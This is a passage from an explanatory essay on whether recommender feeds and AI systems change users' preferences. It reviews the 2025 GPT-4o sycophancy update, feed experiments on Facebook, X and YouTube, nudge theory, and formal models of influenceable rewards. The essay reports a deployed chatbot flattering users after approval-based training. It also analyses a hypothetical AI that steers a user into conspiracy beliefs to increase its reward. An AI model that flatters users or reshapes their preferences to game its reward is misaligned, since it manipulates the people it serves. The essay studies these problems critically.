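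In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, it explained that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. This "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that several training changes had combined to cause the problem and that the chatbot's memory feature made it worse. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because the other results were good.

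This is much better evidence about a deployed system than any simulation, though it comes from OpenAI's own account. It shows that training on approval can contribute to flattery in a real product, but OpenAI made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. It also covers only the model's behaviour, so it does not show whether three days of flattery changed anyone who used it. Georgetown Law's brief followed a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Such cases are reason to investigate, but they cannot show how common this harm is or what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

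OpenAI's update was relatively easy to catch because the flattery was noticeable in ordinary conversations. If a model behaved this way with only 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, it would seem normal to the other 98% and probably to most testers. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 2% of them would be 10 million.

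## What field experiments show about changes in users

Simulated users change only in the ways researchers programmed. To find out whether a feed changes real people, researchers have to assign feeds at random and survey everyone afterwards. Few teams have done this, because companies control the feeds. The best-known experiment, run with Meta's help, found no measurable effect on political attitudes. A later experiment on X, run without the company's help, found that switching the algorithm on changed some attitudes, but switching it off did not change them back.

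### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to work with 17 academics on studies of that year's US presidential election. Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. One of these studies appeared as *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, which Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues published in 2023. They randomly assigned consenting adults to either their usual algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

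People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than people with the usual feed. *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, from the University of Texas at Austin, reports that the average participant with the usual feed spent 73% more time there each day than the average US user, compared with 37% more for the average participant with the chronological feed (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Savchuk (2023), in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, reports that people with the chronological feed spent more time on sites such as TikTok, YouTube and Reddit instead.

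The content also changed, partly for the worse. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. Uncivil posts fell by 43%, from 3.2% to about 1.8%. Political posts became 15% more common. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. The rest of the feed came from sources with mixed or moderate audiences.

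The two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party), issue polarisation (disagreement over policy), political knowledge, or whether they said they had voted.

The experiment was large enough to detect an average change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so a large effect from three months of a chronological feed is very unlikely. But affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over four decades, or roughly 0.03 a year. The study might therefore have missed an effect big enough to undo a whole year of that growth.

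Two companion experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes specified in advance. Another team removed reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds, which more than halved the share of political news they saw. Participants knew less about the news afterwards but were no less polarised.

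Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months might have been too short, that people have other sources of information, or that the platforms had already existed for a long time. If the last explanation is right, the experiment began too late to measure the algorithm's effect.

### Meta's emergency measures

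The usual feed, which served as the comparison, also changed during the experiment because Meta introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures around the election. These were meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other harmful posts. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Guess and colleagues did not report the measures.

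In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22% (1 − 0.591 ÷ 0.76), about half as large.

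That is only a rough guide, because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with at least two reports as untrustworthy. The dates also match poorly, since 40 days of the experiment came before election day. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write, which covers twelve of the 63 measures. Meta withdrew some of them at the end of November or in early December, then restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The public does not know when most of the others were in force.

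The dispute is mainly about what people saw. It weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects users from untrustworthy content, which Meta's critics rightly questioned. It does less to explain the null result on attitudes, though the emergency measures may have made the algorithmic feed less polarising than usual and so hidden a benefit of the chronological feed. The researchers stand by their results. Neil Malhotra, one of the lead authors, told Savchuk that the research applies only to the algorithms of autumn 2020 and does not mean social media never polarised anyone.

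### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A full test of an algorithm's effects takes it away from people who have used it for years and gives it to people who have been doing without it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did both at once.

The researchers recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month through the survey company YouGov. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic "For you" feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using, and paid them to stay on it. The experiment ran between July and September 2023, and the average participant took part for seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second.

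This created four groups. The 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed either stayed on it or switched to the algorithmic feed, and the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed either stayed on it or switched to the chronological one. Each group of switchers had a comparison group that started on the same feed and stayed on it.

Switching the algorithm on made users 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and less likely to have cut down on using X.

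The table gives the effects on combined measures, in standard deviations. Starred figures are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
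| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 is small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 55% of the people who switched the algorithm on would be more conservative than the average person who did not, compared with 50% if it had no effect. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. But Gauthier and colleagues combined all the policy and news questions into one index partly to avoid picking out a few chance results, and the effect still appeared in that index.

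The index in the last column is slightly above zero, and its reported significance level implies a confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the index would be about −0.12. A shortage of participants cannot explain the difference, since the switch-off part of the experiment had three times as many participants as the switch-on part.

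The political shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. The algorithm changed opinions about particular issues, some of which were new in the summer of 2023, but it doesn't appear to have made anyone change parties. Such opinions are probably easier to influence than a lifelong party loyalty.

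### What the algorithm showed

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model, Llama 3, labelled each post's political leaning and the type of account it came from. The table shows the average share of posts in each category. The categories overlap because an activist's post can also be conservative or liberal.

| Posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
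|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

After adjusting for differences between users and survey dates, Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news outlets were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, and posts from activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were about 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

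The algorithmic feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Users who switched the algorithm on lost more than half of their news posts, a much larger change than any in political balance, and saw more posts from activists and entertainers. The experiment changed all of this at once, so it can't show whether the extra conservative posts, the missing news or something else changed people's opinions.

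The political tilt also does not show that anyone at X intended it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted the most engaging content, which happened to be more conservative at that time.

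### Whom people chose to follow

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because users follow accounts the algorithm has shown them. They checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed at the end of the study. Among people who began with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Those who switched it on were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as those who left it on.

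The researchers then tested whether the new follows changed what people would see without the algorithm. They compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm and people who had not, which they could do because the browser extension recorded both feeds, whichever one a person used. The algorithm could affect the chronological feeds only by changing whom people followed.

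Conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had used the algorithm, a relative increase of 60%. There was no such difference before the experiment. This is the study's most direct evidence that a feed can have a lasting effect on its users' choices, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the comparison depends on roughly 150 people in that group.

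The woman with the sailing videos may be in the same position. Suppose the algorithm showed her some sailing channels and she now follows six of them. If she switches to a chronological feed, she will still see boats every day, all from accounts she chose to follow.

### Doubts about the X experiment

People who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older than those who had kept the default. More of them had been to college, and more used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. But they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. Somebody who goes into the settings to turn an algorithm off may care more about controlling what she reads, and might react differently when she has to turn it back on.

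This matters more for comparing the two halves of the experiment than for either half alone. Random assignment makes it likely that switching the algorithm on caused the change in attitudes among people who had been using the chronological feed. But the effect on the other 76% when they first used the algorithm may have been larger, smaller or absent.

The study's description of its result as an effect of "initial exposure" is also questionable. Because the algorithmic feed was the default, many people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before. If that earlier use had a lasting effect, one might expect another seven weeks to change little. The algorithm may have changed since then, or each period of use may have a further effect, but the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

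Compliance is a smaller problem. For most participants, the only evidence of it is their own reports, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed the browser extension, 89% were on the right feed. The main figures compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it, so any noncompliance would probably make the effects look smaller.

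The results cover only active users of one platform over one summer. On another network, or in a country where the most engaging political accounts are on the left, the shift could be in the opposite direction. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling the researchers, as Meta did in 2020.

### Changing one ingredient of a feed

Neither large experiment changed affective polarisation, possibly because replacing a whole feed changes many things whose effects may cancel out. In the Meta study, the chronological feed had fewer uncivil posts but more from untrustworthy sources. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one feature of the feed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which appeared in *Science* in November 2025.

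A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed on X and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up 10.6% of the average feed. The extension rearranged the feed before the participant saw it, which took about three seconds the first time.

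A total of 1,256 people completed one of two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024. All of them used their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, some participants in the first experiment had hostile posts pushed far down the page, which cut the number they saw by 91%. Some in the second were shown extra hostile posts that agreed with their own politics, which raised their exposure by 23%. The rest kept their normal feeds.

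Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. About three-quarters of all participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have guessed which answers the researchers wanted.

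Both effects were barely statistically significant, with confidence intervals that began at about 0.2 degrees. Oddly, a 23% increase in exposure had as large an effect as a 91% cut. People may react more strongly to added hostility than to reduced hostility, or the true effects may differ more than the estimates do.

Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the rise in US affective polarisation. The comparison gives a sense of their size, but the national rise has lasted, whereas nobody knows whether the experimental change lasted through the following week. The effects on mood seem to have been brief. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were less angry and sad, and people who saw more were angrier and sadder. When they looked back over the whole week, the differences were no longer significant.

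The re-ranking had no significant effect on how often people liked or reposted, or on how long they spent on X. A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users recruited between July and October 2024. Four of the rankings aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news. The researchers again found a statistically significant reduction in polarisation, which makes it less likely that Piccardi and colleagues' result was a fluke. They also found significant effects on positive user experiences and active time on the platforms.

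### Short exposure on YouTube

YouTube has a reputation for leading viewers towards increasingly extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a website they built to look like YouTube and recommendations they had collected from the real site.

In three of the four experiments, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four suggestions. For some, three of the four suggestions had the same political slant as the video they had just watched. Others got two from each side. Everyone watched up to five videos over 15 to 30 minutes, then answered questions about policy, the parties and the media. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a set sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same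 level.

Slanted recommendations changed which videos the 8,883 participants chose and how long they spent on the site, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The experiment could detect such effects, since the opening video did change the attitudes of moderates. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, and Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects from years of viewing or among a small number of vulnerable people.

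*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) tested whether YouTube's recommendations are more partisan than its users' own choices. Researchers trained automated accounts on the viewing histories of real people. One account then kept watching what the person had watched, while others followed only the recommendations. On average, the recommendations led to less partisan videos than the person had chosen.

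This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's software was pushing partisan viewers toward extremes at the time. But it concerns videos rather than attitudes, because a bot has no opinions to change. The study also treats the person's own choices as a measure of her intrinsic preference. If earlier recommendations had helped form that preference, the study would attribute part of the loop's effect to her.

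### Why switching off a loop does not measure what it has done

The effect of an algorithmic feed on someone who has used it for years has two parts:

total effect = what fades when the algorithm stops + what remains

An experiment that switches the algorithm off measures only the effect of posts that the algorithm alone would show, and only as much of that effect as fades before the final survey. Suppose that years with an algorithmic feed have moved a woman's opinion by 10 points, 8 of them because of accounts she now follows and 2 because of posts that only the algorithm would show her. If she spends seven weeks with a chronological feed, her opinion will move back by 2 points at most, because she will still see the accounts she follows. Researchers who took that change as the algorithm's whole effect would underestimate it by at least a factor of five.

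*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed. The simulated feed shows users only the prominent accounts they have already retweeted, so the switch only spreads their attention more evenly among accounts they already know. If the algorithm first introduced them to those accounts, the switch would leave that influence in place.

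Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting follows help explain Meta's null result. This is plausible, but an algorithm that had never changed anyone's politics would produce a null result too. Many Facebook connections are also friends and relatives, so the algorithm may have had less influence than X's over whom users connected to. Nobody can repeat the part of the X experiment in which the algorithm was switched on for long-time Facebook users, because they have already been exposed to Facebook's algorithm.

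A better test of persistence would use the same people throughout. Researchers could switch the algorithm on for a random half of chronological users, switch it off again after seven weeks, and keep surveying everyone for a year. If the two groups' opinions still differed at the end, the effect would have outlasted the algorithm, and differences between people who prefer different feeds could not explain it.

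Even this would miss effects that spread between users. Iyer notes that participants with Meta's chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. If a friend found an angry article through the algorithm and shared it, the article could also reach the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues add that such experiments do not capture how ranking changes what people post. The Twitter audit had the same limit. To measure these effects, researchers would have to switch the algorithm for entire communities and compare them with others.

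Some experiments have gone further and paid people to leave a platform, which removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation, mainly on measures such as how often people saw news that favoured their own side. The effect on feelings towards the parties was not significant. In another experiment, before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook appeared to lower net support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave a platform also lose their groups, messages and advertisements, and gain free time, so these experiments cannot show how much of any change was due to the algorithm.

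## Whose preferences count when a product changes them

A company that says it only gives people what they want has to say whether it means the wants they had before they used its product, the wants they have now, or some mixture. A woman who wants sailing videos in June may not have wanted them in May. Judging the same feed by her earlier wants and by her current ones can lead to opposite conclusions.

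### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein wrote in *Nudge* (2008) that they aimed to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". This resembles the companies' defence because the standard is the person's own judgement, not the designer's.

Sunstein (2017) defends the test in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* with invented examples. Luke has heart disease, sometimes forgets his pills and is glad of his doctor's text reminders. Edna had long meant to join her university's pension plan and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Both wanted the outcome before the nudge and still want it afterwards, so the test gives the same result at either time. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits when graphic pictures appear on the packets. Like the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, he is divided, and the nudge helps the side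 of him whose judgement he endorses.

The economist Robert Sugden accepts the test in cases like these but thinks that Thaler and Sunstein apply it too broadly. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) argues that they switch between two meanings of "judged by themselves". Sometimes they mean a judgement the person actually holds, like Ted's, and sometimes the judgement that person would hold with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Sugden's example is Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years because he believes it is sensible, not because he gives in to temptation. A nudge towards salad would follow the judgement of an imaginary, better-informed Bill, and somebody else would have to decide what that judgement would be.

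They also disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replied that this set a very low bar and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He suggested counting the people who use tools to restrain themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a panic button that locked a gambler out for a fixed period, and gamblers used it to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is one user in 900 each week, and could be as many as 6% of users over a year. The people who most need such a button may also be the least likely to press it.

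### When the nudge shapes the judge

The test is less useful when a person's judgement depends on the nudge. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose default health plan is cheap and limited. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, her default is an expensive plan with fuller cover, and she likes it just as much. Whichever plan the designer picks, Mary will say that the designer was right. Sunstein himself raises the objection that choice architects "might be engineering the very judgment from which they are claiming authority" (quoted in Kniess, 2021, *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*).

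Sunstein replies that the test still rules some things out. In his example, Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and then she eats salad and enjoys that. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test. To choose among the nudges that pass, Sunstein would study people's welfare directly, or find out what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. He adds that he and Thaler accept that nudging is paternalistic, and that they meant the test only to limit what paternalists may do.

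The limit is real, but it does little to restrain an app. A company that tests designs on millions of users and keeps those that bring people back has already dropped the ones people dislike enough to leave. Some of the remaining designs suited users' existing tastes and others changed those tastes, and users may approve of both kinds.

Sugden thinks Sunstein also assumes too readily that the new judgement is settled. In another of Sunstein's examples, a doctor persuades Thomas to have an operation by stressing what he could lose without it. Sugden imagines that, shortly before the operation, Thomas reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. If Thomas's judgement depends on the context, we can't use it to decide which context he should choose in. A satisfaction survey at the end of a session has the same problem, because the user might answer differently at breakfast.

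Kniess is more concerned with lasting changes. Hiding burgers in a cafeteria for a day won't stop people liking them, but a permanent layout may gradually change people's tastes, through repeated exposure or because they take a default as a sign of what others do. Kniess calls this preference architecture, and uses it against a main argument for nudging, that someone has to arrange the options anyway, so they may as well arrange them to help people. If that argument justifies nudging, it also seems to permit governments to shape what people want, which Thaler and Sunstein mostly hope to avoid.

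Sunstein answered in *Why Nudge?* that any influence on people's ends is likely to be "of a modest kind". Kniess finds it unclear what "modest" means here. A taste in cars may be trivial, but nothing confines the influence to trivial tastes, and if nudges barely affected people there would be little reason to use them. The experiments on feeds give Sunstein some support over short periods, since seven weeks of X's algorithm moved attitudes only slightly, but they cannot show whether the effect would still be modest after ten years.

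### One feed, two verdicts

In the ten-round example, the user's chance of clicking on outrage rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as she sees more of it, while her chance of clicking on calm items stays at 0.5. The table scores two feeds from three standpoints, on the generous assumption that her chance of clicking on an item measures how much she likes it.

| Tastes used to judge | Ten calm items | Ten outrage items |
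|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Her tastes after ten outrage items | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Her tastes as they are in each round | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The calm feed scores higher by her initial tastes, 5.0 to 4.0, and the outrage feed scores higher by her final tastes, 8.0 to 5.0. Both calculations are correct, and more data about her would not settle which feed is better, so the designer has to choose a standpoint. A company that maximises total clicks has chosen the standpoint in the last row, even if nobody there discussed it.

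Judging by final tastes is also complicated because those tastes depend on which feed she saw. After ten calm items, her tastes would be unchanged, and she would still prefer calm by 5.0 to 4.0. Each feed produces a user who approves of it, just as each health plan leaves Mary content.

A defender of the outrage feed can say that the woman now likes outrage, and that showing her calm items to suit tastes she no longer has would overrule her. This is a good argument for showing her outrage in round eleven, but a much weaker one for showing it in round one, when she preferred calm and the company could still have left her that way.

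### Decision problems with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this choice of standpoint into mathematics. They extend the Markov decision process, the model that Kasirzadeh and Evans used, by adding the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can now change the person as well as the world:

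(state, *θ*) + action → (new state, new *θ*)

Each *θ* has its own reward function, so different versions of the person can score the same event differently. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best according to every *θ* she could reach. The ten-round feed is ambiguous in this sense.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would score each showing at −100 now, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points at the first step, regains them at the second and is ahead from the third.

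Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it means for a system to serve a person whose preferences it changes. The table applies them to the ten-round feed, assuming that without the system she would see only calm items and her tastes would stay the same.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Feed it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Outrage |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Outrage |
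| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Calm |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the system | Calm |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the system must not alter how her tastes develop | Calm |
| Myopic reward | Hers at each moment, with no planning ahead | Calm |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer names as correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could exist | Calm |

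Real-time and final reward both rely on judgements that the system can shape. Recommenders that plan ahead to maximise clicks come closest to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of problems in which a person has one of two sets of tastes and a change from one to the other is permanent. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will change her tastes if the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run. Final reward gives the system even more freedom, because it leaves out what the person thought beforehand. It would favour converting Bob even in a problem with only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, and suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter users.

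Initial reward and natural shifts use judgements that the system can't influence, but they can still serve people badly. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the designers measure his preferences, a system that follows initial reward will keep him believing, and will pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Natural shifts allow for the ways he would have changed without the system, but give it no credit for helping him do better than that. Neither notion prevents all influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would talk him into poetry and keep him there, miserable. One that used natural shifts would do the same, because without it he would have kept longing to be a poet.

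The myopic and constrained notions restrict what the system can do. A myopic recommender won't spend rounds cultivating a taste for outrage, but it will serve clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead would avoid that mistake. The constrained notion forbids any effect on how tastes develop, even the kind a music teacher is supposed to have. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy it allowed was to do nothing.

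Privileged reward works well if the designers know which preferences are right, but that is what they were trying to find out. Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD, which permits influence only if every possible version of the person finds the result at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. A good therapy chatbot might qualify. However, any single version can veto a policy, and in Bob's case the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

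ParetoUD also depends heavily on what would happen without the system. Suppose the woman in the ten-round example would otherwise have seen no items, which every version of her scores at zero. Ten calm items now pass the test, but so do ten outrage items and any mixture of the two. A company can therefore easily show that its feed leaves nobody worse off if it compares the feed with showing nothing.

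Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics may not determine the right answer. The influence can start to look desirable if Bob's story changes but the numbers stay the same. For example, if Bob can't stand jazz but comes to love it because a friend keeps playing it to him, few people would call the friend manipulative.

### Choosing on behalf of earlier and later selves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines transformative experiences as those that teach someone what a thing is like, which she could not have known otherwise, and also alter her core preferences or goals. L. A. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, asks her audience to imagine a one-time chance to become a humane vampire that drinks only the blood of farmed animals. All your friends have done it and say it is amazing, but they are judging it as vampires and you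 have to decide while still human. In a later paper, *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no unique answer here, because people might be happy either way.

Asking people both before and after the change would block the outrage feed, since the user prefers calm at the start, but Pettigrew (2023) argues in *Nudging for changing selves* that it isn't enough. He imagines someone who values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she adopts a child, she will come to value the two lives at only 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood both before and after, so a nudge to adopt would pass this test, yet it would take her from a life she values at 120 to one she values at 12.

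Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves who live at different times, and to have her present self decide for them all by giving each self a weight and adding up the weighted values. With three-quarters of the weight on her present self and a quarter on her future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying childless scores 120, because her values would not change, so the nudge fails.

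If only the first and last selves count, the same weights give ten outrage items in the ten-round feed a score of ¾ × 4.0 + ¼ × 8.0 = 5.0, the same as ten calm ones. On this account, a user who gave her later self slightly more than a quarter of the weight should prefer the outrage items. She could avoid that conclusion if she found her later self's values morally abhorrent, since Pettigrew allows people to give such a self no weight. She could also deny that clicking on something means liking it.

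These weights belong to the user, so a designer would have to find out what they are, but many people have never decided how much their future selves should count. Pettigrew thinks it is wrong for a government to exploit this by nudging someone towards ends she would not have set for herself, because that lets the government shape its citizens' ends. He adds that the worry may extend to any actor with very significant power over a person's life. It is debatable whether a social network has that much power, but the case is stronger for one that someone uses for several hours a day than for a cafeteria.

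### Learning to like jazz

Coming to love jazz seems like a good change, and coming to crave outrage seems like a bad one. The difference might be how the change happened, whether the person later approves of it, or what she now wants.

The philosopher Jon Elster's best-known illustration of adaptive preferences is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer feels deprived, but only because it has adjusted its wants to what it can get. Kniess mentions women who accept unfair gender roles to avoid stigma, an example Sunstein used in 1991 to argue that governments should sometimes override existing preferences. A feed could have a milder effect of this kind. Someone who never sees local news in it may stop missing local news, and her contentment would then be weak evidence that the feed serves her well.

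In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) describe a healthier process, in which people try something, notice how it feels and adjust. A would-be astronaut who keeps skipping the gym but loves her astrochemistry course may learn that research on Earth suits her better. A new jazz listener often does much the same, keeping some albums and giving up on others.

How someone acquired a preference doesn't settle whether it is a good one. Many people love jazz because their parents played it at home, and their taste is no worse for it. A person can also come to believe a conspiracy theory through diligent research. Similarly, Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that a person can reason well under a nudge and still guide herself towards the designer's ends. A hidden or one-sided process is a reason for suspicion, especially if the influence would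 stop working once the person noticed it, but it doesn't prove that the change was bad.

If a product gives someone a new taste and a year later she wishes she had never developed it, her regret counts heavily against the change. Her approval would count for less, because the change may have produced it. Fabian and Dold discuss a proposal to put smaller plates in cafeterias, meant to correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food. Customers were just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But plate size also suggests how much it is normal to eat, so the smaller plates may have introduced a bias instead of removing one, and the customers' satisfaction doesn't show which happened.

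Sugden's point about context suggests making this criterion tougher by asking people in several settings, including after a month away from the product, whether they approve of their new preference. Someone who has come to love jazz should still approve, while someone who has come to crave outrage might not. But a true convert, like Paul's vampires, would approve in every setting.

Judging a change by its content avoids the circle, because the standard doesn't come from the person whose tastes have changed. Kniess uses the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things such as health and wealth that are useful for almost any plan of life. When people's preferences are easy to shape, Kniess thinks governments should shape them in ways that increase those goods. When preferences are firm, governments should respect them, unless the preferences are unfair to others or satisfying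 them would lead to future preferences that erode people's share of those goods.

A standard based on primary goods would count against a feed that taught people to stay up until three in the morning. It doesn't help a recommender choose between jazz, opera and sailing, and most of a recommender's choices are of that kind. Primary goods can also conflict, as health and wealth do in arguments over regulation, and Kniess leaves the priorities to democratic debate. A company has no such debate to appeal to. If it steered users towards its own list of goods, they might benefit, but it could no longer say that it only gives people what they want.

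The three criteria agree about a taste for jazz learned from a friend, and about a craving that someone picked up unknowingly, regrets and loses sleep over. They conflict in the case of the people on X who switched the algorithm on and then followed conservative accounts. Researchers assigned them to use the algorithm, and nobody told them which way it leaned. But they chose the accounts themselves, and most would probably stand by the choice. Democrats and Republicans would disagree about whether more conservative views are a change for the better, and X could not side with either and still call itself politically neutral.

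## Whether options can be presented neutrally

Thaler and Sunstein argued in 2008 that nobody can lay out options without favouring some of them. If they are right, a company can't avoid deciding which preferences count by trying to present its options neutrally. They were defending nudging by governments and employers, but their argument is also relevant to feeds and apps, whose designers have to put something at the top of the screen.

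### The inevitability argument

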